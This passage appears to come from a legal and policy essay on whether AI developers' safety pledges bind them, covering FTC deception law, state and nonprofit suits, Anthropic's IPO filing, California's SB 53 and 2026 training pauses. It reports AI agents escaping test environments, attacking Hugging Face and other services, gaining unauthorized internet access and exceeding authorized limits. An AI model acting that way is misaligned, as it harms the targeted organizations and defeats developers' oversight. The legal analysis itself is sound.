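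The original scandal did far more damage. Facebook's shares fell about 18% in the ten days after the Cambridge Analytica reports, though they recovered within two months. The reaction was bigger than any found for missed climate targets, which fits the theory that reputation matters most when a company harms the people it deals with. Part of the fall must have come from fear of regulation.

### Why the first breach is cheap

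The FTC normally responds to a company's first deception with an order to stop, and can seek civil penalties only if the company breaks the order. It can seek money without a prior order if a company breaks a specific FTC rule, such as its children's privacy rule. The FTC used to recover consumers' losses by going straight to federal court, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The agency can still seek refunds after winning an administrative case, but it must prove that the conduct was plainly dishonest or fraudulent.

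A company that treats its pledge as an option would therefore expect its first breach to bring little more than legal fees and bad press. Later breaches would cost more. In the earlier option model, breaking the pledge cost $2 billion in lost trust. If the company were under an order and expected a $5 billion penalty as well, it would accept any delay that cost less than $7 billion, but it would still skip the test in the year when waiting cost $10 billion.

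Delay weakens the threat further. Nearly seven years passed between the order against Facebook and the penalty. A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would treat a $5 billion penalty seven years away as a cost of about $2.4 billion today. A company that expects the AI race to end soon, and values next year's dollar at 50 cents, would treat it as about $39 million.

None of this gives a company the right to pay instead of complying. A company that pays the penalty and carries on as before commits new violations, and a judge can order it to stop. The theory of efficient breach also requires compensating those harmed, but Facebook's $5 billion went to the US Treasury. Users had to bring their own class action, which Facebook's parent company agreed in 2022 to settle for $725 million. The history of the order supports the option reading as a prediction of how a calculating company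 might behave, but not as an account of what Facebook's statements meant.

### Lying about a plan and failing to keep it

A promise can also be a fraud, but only if the speaker didn't mean to keep it when he made it. In the classic case, *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company said in a prospectus that they were borrowing money from the public to improve and expand the business, when they really wanted it to pay pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen held that they had misstated a fact, because the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

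American courts apply the same rule and don't infer fraud merely from a failure to perform. Musk had Brockman's private notes as evidence of what OpenAI's founders intended, but even he dropped his fraud claims before trial. A case against Anthropic over its pause pledge would be much weaker. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the evidence suggests that its leaders meant to follow it until they changed their minds.

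Deception under Section 5 doesn't require intent. Suppose a developer writes on its website in January that outside experts test every major model, and means it. In June the launch team skips the test to meet a deadline. Nobody tells the people who run the website, so the sentence stays up until September. The developer committed no fraud in January, but from June to September it was probably deceiving its customers, even if nobody there noticed.

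A finding of deception is therefore poor evidence about whether a pledge was sincere. It shows that the words and the conduct didn't match, which could be true of a broken promise, an option, a policy that someone forgot to update, or empty talk. A finding of promissory fraud would be much stronger evidence of intention, but such fraud is so hard to prove that government lawyers usually allege deception instead.

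### The FTC and nine states in 2026

An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that the agency was examining whether increasingly autonomous AI could put consumers at risk, and that it hadn't said whether it had found any violation. No charges appear to have followed by late November. The investigation may not involve the companies' promises at all, since Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which the FTC can prove without a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If the FTC does turn to promises, it could look at the companies' websites and at the accord that several of them signed at the White House on 29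 September.

Florida was the first state to sue. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed an 83-page complaint against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June that relies heavily on OpenAI's public statements. According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, the complaint opens with a screenshot of the company's parental controls page, which described ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", followed by a paragraph that reads only "Not so". Florida alleges that OpenAI assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers even though its own documents had warned since at least 2023 that the model could coach people in committing crimes. The state also cites a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT and a shooting at Florida State University, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘People are getting hurt’* (2026).

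"Built with safety in mind" is a weak basis for a deception claim on its own. OpenAI could say that the phrase is true if the engineers thought about safety at all, or that it's too vague for anyone to rely on. Florida has a better case if it can show that OpenAI told parents something specific, such as that a control would block certain conversations, and that OpenAI knew the control often failed. Florida doesn't have to prove that Altman meant to deceive anyone to establish deception under its statute, and courts applying the statute give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. Proof of knowledge would still help, because the statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation if a company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

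A state can seek those penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually can't. If a court counted 100,000 misled parents as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, but it is uncertain how a court would count them.

On 28 September Uthmeier also asked for a temporary injunction. Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, reports his argument that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology. He wants the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that any rules should apply to the whole industry. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The request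 is broad for a case about misleading statements, since a judge who finds that a company misled parents would more naturally order it to correct its statements or fix the product.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Field (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*, they accuse the company of "knowingly" misleading the public. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks, and that they want penalties and an end to the misleading claims. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI has let commercial priorities override its original public-interest mission. Its case therefore comes closest to involving the kind of pledge Musk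 sued over, though Arizona doesn't need to show that it gave OpenAI any money.

The eight states also say that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which summarizes the Reuters account. They ask the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No court appears to have ruled on the states' claims yet. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's parental controls and age-specific protections, and said no system is perfect.

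Nearly all the statements at issue in these suits were made to sell a product to the people it allegedly hurt, and consumer law fits such statements well. It is harder to apply to a pledge about biological weapons or runaway AI, which ordinary users may never have read and which may not have affected their decision to subscribe. A company could therefore lose all of these suits and still face little legal risk over its pause pledge.

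### A suit that needs no broken promise

On 12 November, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* sets out the four nonprofits' case under a California statute that bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. They argue that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as public health and safety. They want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models.

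This theory does not depend on whether a company kept its pledges, or made any. The nonprofits use the companies' statements as evidence that the companies knew about the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions two of these statements. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that there was a 25% chance of disaster. The complaint also cites a version of Anthropic's prospectus, filed two days earlier, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

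An AI company that publicly warns about its models is less likely to deceive customers, but it gives plaintiffs evidence for a nuisance or negligence case against it. Keeping its safety pledges may still help in court, because careful testing is relevant to whether it acted unreasonably.

The nonprofits face serious difficulties. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this statute have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff and resources to deal with the practice it objects to. Even then, a judge might be reluctant to halt an industry over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The nonprofits try to address this in their complaint by listing incidents that have already happened, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

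| Proceeding | Date | Role of the companies' statements | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry into several AI companies | Confirmed 30 September | Not disclosed | No violation announced |
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | Filed 1 June | Allegedly misled parents and other users | Request for an injunction pending in mid-November |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Filed 14 October | Allegedly misled users, though the nuisance claims don't depend on that | No ruling reported |
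| Four nonprofits against five developers | Filed 12 November | Evidence that the companies knew of the danger | No ruling reported |

### What investors can sue over

Investors can also sue a company that misleads them, but vague assurances rarely give them a case. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after the chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over false expense reports. Hurd had publicly praised the company's code of ethics. The Ninth Circuit held that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and doesn't assure investors that everyone will always follow it. The judges worried that if breaking a code made it a false statement, almost any misconduct by an executive would be securities fraud.

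In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had policies for complying with Medicare rules and spent significant resources on them. Regulators then found serious failures and temporarily barred it from enrolling new customers in some of its plans. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit, which it called "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". The court treated Cigna's statements about integrity as puffery and considered the rest too general to assure anyone that the company was in compliance.

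An AI company that tells investors it takes safety seriously would probably win on the same grounds. But a developer that says a named laboratory tested its latest model for six weeks has made a factual claim, and investors may have a case if it's false. Shareholders had more success against Massey Energy, a coal company that had stressed its commitment to safety and published injury rates that compared well with its industry's. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, a federal judge let the shareholders' suit proceed, and it settled for $265 million. The published injury rates strengthened their case, as did the obvious importance of safety to a mining company's value.

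Plans and forecasts usually get more protection. Under a 1995 law, a company generally isn't liable for a forward-looking statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove the company knew the statement was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Investors have no record of how such a company's earlier forecasts turned out, and the company has an unusually strong reason to exaggerate.

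An IPO is riskier still, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a material false statement in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, even if the mistake was honest. Investors generally don't have to show that they relied on the false statement.

Anthropic's IPO shows how much money could be involved. It sold 956 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Suppose it had falsely stated in the filing that outsiders tested all its models, and the shares fell to $73 when the truth came out. Investors who had bought in the offering and still held their shares could claim $10 a share, or up to $9.6 billion, nearly twice Facebook's penalty. Anthropic could reduce that sum by proving that something else had caused part of the fall. The rule covers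 only what was untrue when the filing took effect, so if Anthropic honestly described a plan and abandoned it a year later, the prospectus would still have been accurate.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi,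 adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Much of the rest of the filing consists of warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's statement that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also admits that AI might progress faster than the company can test and safeguard new models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that they will be right. The company also warns that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures.

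These accounts don't show whether Anthropic told investors that it may amend or abandon its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had already reserved the power to amend the policy in the policy itself, so repeating this in the prospectus would add little. A promise to investors not to weaken the policy would be much more surprising, and none appears in these accounts. The judgement calls that NDTV Profit describes are consistent with a company that decides each release for itself, under whatever rules it has at the time.

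Reuters had seen a draft of the filing two months earlier. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending uncertain but believed "the market will reward" trustworthy AI. This is close to Klein and Leffler's theory, in which customers pay a premium that makes it worthwhile for a seller to stay honest. Anthropic evidently hopes for that premium but wouldn't tell investors to count on it. It also said that its revenue depends on new models and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

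The risk factors reveal little about Anthropic's intentions. Lawyers draft them to prevent lawsuits, and a company that faces strict liability without the usual safe harbour has every reason to warn about anything it can think of. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The filing would warn that Anthropic might misjudge a release however committed the company was to its safety policy. The length of the section is slightly stronger evidence. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer and went public under the same law a few months earlier, needed only 38 pages for its risk factors, though Anthropic might simply have had more cautious lawyers.

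A company can be penalized for warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2019 Facebook paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $100 million, separately from the FTC penalty, because it had told investors for more than two years that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone had. Anthropic warns that its models could get into other organizations' systems, and investors would need to know if they had already done so. The company did disclose at least one past incident, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool to attack about 30 targets.

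The financial terms are better evidence than the warnings because they bind the company. According to thezvi, who quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it. If the payments are even, that is between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion a month. A company that expected to stop training for a long period would want contracts it could suspend, so Anthropic hasn't arranged its business as though it expects to stop. It could still afford to stop for a while, because it could use some of the chips to serve its existing models during a pause, and it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

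thezvi's own reading is that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. If that's right, what Anthropic told investors matches version 3.0 of its policy fairly well. It describes a company with safety plans of its own and a larger commitment that depends on its rivals. On its website, Anthropic introduces an account of how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, which is also careful wording. There is no obvious gap between what it tells the public in 2026 and what it says when a false statement could get it sued. In early 2025, when the policy's first page still promised not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, a prospectus with these warnings would have looked much less consistent with it.

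Investors bought the shares anyway, at a price above the range Anthropic had aimed for. On 19 November the shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, up 17%. Buyers may have liked Anthropic's reputation for safety, its freedom to keep releasing models, or just its revenue of $16.3 billion in six months.

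## California's law on published safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (Senate Bill 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a company can be penalized for not following its own safety framework, even if it has not deceived anyone.

### The duty to publish and comply

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act. The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers need a framework, and the penalty clause covers only them. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must still publish a basic report on each new model, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

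A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. So a promise to protect teenagers from a chatbot probably wouldn't become binding just because a company put it in the same document.

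Large developers must also publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outsiders took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. Google's 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have broken this rule. The act makes an exception for giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it, but that probably would not have covered Google's release to hundreds of millions of free users.

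### Changes, false statements and enforcement

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The deadline for publishing a changed framework falls after the change. Suppose a company drops a test from its framework on 1 March, releases a model on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. It has met the deadline, but nobody who relied on the old version had any warning. The state could argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes another. The company would also have to describe on 2 March how it had followed its framework, which it could hardly do without revealing the change or misleading people. The act largely writes into law the view that safety commitments are revisable policies, but it doesn't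 require advance notice of revisions.

The act also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so the ban is less strict than the FTC's rule on deception.

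Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private citizens can't sue over a company's failure to comply. However, employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents can report a breach, such as skipping a required test, to the attorney general, and can sue if the company retaliates. Contracts that stop them from reporting are illegal. Leike's team at OpenAI did not have this way to report a breach in 2024.

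### How strict the framework is

The company still decides how much to promise. An earlier draft of the bill prescribed no particular standards for the plans, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final act doesn't either. The act doesn't require companies to pause, meet a minimum level of security or run specific tests.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to allow six weeks of outside testing before every release, and another promises that senior staff will consider the results of internal tests. If the first company allows only five weeks, it breaks the law and the state can fine it. The second company can release a model without any outside testing and still comply, even though it has been less careful.

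A company has some control over when it must report. The act requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the company's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a case where this could matter. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told her organization, the Midas Project, that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones. It published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think had already been running on that model. If she is right, the report was probably late. If Deep Think was running on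 the old model with more reasoning time, Google could say that it hadn't modified anything.

Legislators first considered a tougher law. To address opponents' concerns, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, among other changes, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly. Gallagher cites an argument for leaving standards out of the law from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define best practices. But without an auditor, the state has to rely on what companies publish, what staff report and what campaigners notice.

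### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Campaigners made the first public allegation of a breach within six weeks of the act taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a rating for models that might help someone do significant damage by hacking.

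*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released a model with High cyber capability without the special safeguards its framework requires for such models. The safeguards are there in case the model itself deceives its makers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring those safeguards whenever a model has High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex that they are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the report was meant to clarify it. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked such autonomy, so on this reading the company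 had complied.

Both steps of OpenAI's defence have problems. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous, and according to Gallagher neither did two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler. OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that one of OpenAI's earlier and weaker models already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". OpenAI could fairly answer that a task lasting several hours isn't what it meant by long-range, but it would have been better to say so in the framework.

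A court would first have to decide how to interpret a framework that the defendant wrote for itself. Judges often resolve ambiguity against the drafter in contract cases but in the defendant's favor in penalty cases. SB 53 directs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps the state, but that instruction may not extend to a company's framework.

Good faith would only partly protect OpenAI. The exemption for reasonable, honest statements applies to the ban on misleading people, but not to the duty to comply. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own framework, its claim to have followed it might be lawful, but failing to follow it would still be a violation. The mistake could reduce the penalty.

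OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its framework before the release and publishing a reason, which it was free to do. xAI could likewise have revised its limit on dishonesty. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the act requires so little. He said a company can adopt whatever plan it likes, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

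The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

### California sues under an older law

California sued OpenAI later in the year over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for documents at the end of September and said the department was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed suit on 16 November.

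Bonta's complaint against OpenAI overlaps with the subject of SB 53, but its caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance statute, not SB 53. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

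Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 is about catastrophes, so it is an awkward fit for an intrusion that killed nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but even a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Unfair Competition Law has no such limits and gives him stronger remedies. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

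The older penalty is much smaller per violation than SB 53's, but as in Florida's suit, a judge might count each misled person as a separate violation. If a million Californians were misled, the maximum under that count would be $2.5 billion per defendant. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful under another statute, and SB 53 states that it doesn't limit existing remedies. Bonta could therefore argue that breaking a framework is an unlawful practice and ask a judge to order the company to follow it. A private plaintiff who had lost money because of the breach might make the same argument. California's Supreme Court has allowed such claims even when the underlying statute gave private citizens no right to sue, but nobody has tested this with SB 53.

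### Is $1 million a price?

OpenAI's reported revenue in August 2026 was running at $40 billion a year, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. A $1 million penalty is so small by comparison that it might seem to give developers an explicit option to follow the framework or pay.

*Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal economist Robert Cooter, distinguishes a price, which someone pays to do something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. A $50 charge at a parking meter is a price, while a $50 ticket for blocking a fire hydrant is a sanction.

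By this definition, SB 53 imposes a sanction. It requires the company to comply, treats failure as a violation, and doesn't offer payment as an alternative. A company that pays a fine must still comply afterward, so the cap on fines doesn't change its duty to comply. But a fine that small might not change the behavior of a company that weighs costs and benefits. In the earlier option model, the maximum fine for one violation would raise the cost of breaking the pledge from $2 billion to $2.001 billion, and the company would skip the test in the same years as before.

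Cooter thought officials should use prices when they can measure the harm but don't know the ideal conduct, and sanctions when they know what people should do but can't measure the harm. With frontier AI, officials can't measure the harm or identify the ideal conduct very well. SB 53 avoids this problem by taking its standard of conduct from the company. Cooter also argued that people respond strongly to changes in the legal standard but only weakly to small changes in the penalty for violating it. A company that sets its own standard can make it loose enough that it never risks a violation.

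Some evidence also suggests that a small fine can be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks, they only counted how many parents collected their children late. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for parents at least ten minutes late, compared with a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. Over the next few weeks, late collections at those six centres rose to about twice their earlier level, while the four without a fine saw no such increase. The six centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late.

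Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made lateness feel like a service they were buying. Or they may have worried that the centre would do something worse, such as refusing to keep their child, and learned from the fine that it wouldn't.

The second explanation could apply to AI developers. Before 2026, a company that broke its framework had to guess at the consequences, and now a statute gives a figure. But the day-care study was one experiment in one city with a very small fine, and a large enough fine would surely have brought parents in on time. The day-care centres also simply added the charge to the parents' bill, whereas a developer pays under SB 53 only after the attorney general has sued it in public and probably demanded its internal documents. A developer could also face worse than a $1 million penalty,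 as Bonta's suit under the older law shows.

The finding that lateness continued after the fine ended may be more relevant. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. If Congress overrode SB 53, companies that had come to see their frameworks as legal compliance might not go back to treating them as promises.

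Other penalties are larger, at least on paper:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time OpenAI would take to earn it at $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 2 seconds |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes |
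| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

A fine of 3% of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion, although the European Commission would use the previous financial year's turnover, which in OpenAI's case was much lower. In the option model, a $1.2 billion fine would be enough to make a company run a test that delayed a release at a cost of $1 billion, even if skipping the test wouldn't lose anyone's trust. It wouldn't be enough in the case of the $10 billion delay. The EU also requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own frameworks say, and the Commission can order a model off the market.

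### Two documents at Anthropic

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher, writing for an organization that campaigns on these issues, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to Anthropic, also mention the separate document.

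Because Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the framework the act requires, it can argue that departing from the policy would break no law. The attorney general might disagree, since the act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policy also fits that description. Either way, Anthropic must be truthful about both documents, because the ban on misleading statements covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general. Anthropic would break the law if it knowingly claimed to have followed its voluntary policy when it hadn't.

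A sincere company could have good reasons for keeping its voluntary policy separate from its statutory framework. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late. If the deadline had been in a statutory framework, that admission would have been evidence of a violation. A company facing that risk has reason to set looser deadlines or keep quiet about small failures, and outsiders would then learn less than they did under the voluntary policy.

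Enforceability probably leads companies to promise less in the documents that courts can enforce, but it's less clear that it weakens their other promises. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in version 3.0 of its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change seven months before the bill became law, and the pledge was in the voluntary document rather than the enforceable one.

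The size of the penalty also makes it harder to explain the thinner document as a financial calculation. If a $1 million fine is too small to stop a company from breaking its framework, it should also be too small to make the company weaken it. Perhaps Anthropic's lawyers want to avoid any violation, whatever the fine. They may also have been thinking of what could follow a violation, such as an injunction or a shareholders' suit.

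Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch attempts to get past other companies' security. The request is only weak evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI was already tightening its own monitoring and the amendment would have imposed the same work on its rivals.

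### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. They must report a serious incident within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. That increase is typical of a sanction rather than a price, since sellers have no reason to charge returning customers more, but $3 million is still less than OpenAI's revenue for an hour.

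Illinois's audit law provides for the independent audits that California's legislators dropped. An auditor might have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, or at least forced OpenAI to fix the wording. Audits would help much less if a framework promises little. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit of its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to comply with. She contrasts this with financial auditing, where a separate board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

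## The 2026 pauses, the White House accord and pledges between rivals

California's act doesn't require a company to stop training a dangerous model, but OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work between July and September 2026. These pauses let outsiders see how frontier developers behave when restraint puts them at a disadvantage.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run, though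 smaller runs and tests continued. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed the resumption only on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders had reason to think the training was still suspended.

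Anthropic admitted in July that its models broke into three real organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

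| Measure | What stopped | Duration | Did a published commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning of models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Arguably |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Apparently not |
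| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Apparently not |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported | Possibly, under its rules for releasing high-risk models |

OpenAI's August pause is the strongest candidate for a kept promise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links it to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version of that framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It didn't decide that Astra was at that level until 1 September, after it had restarted its largest training run, and it began releasing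 the model two days later. OpenAI therefore paused before its rule clearly applied, then decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to continue.

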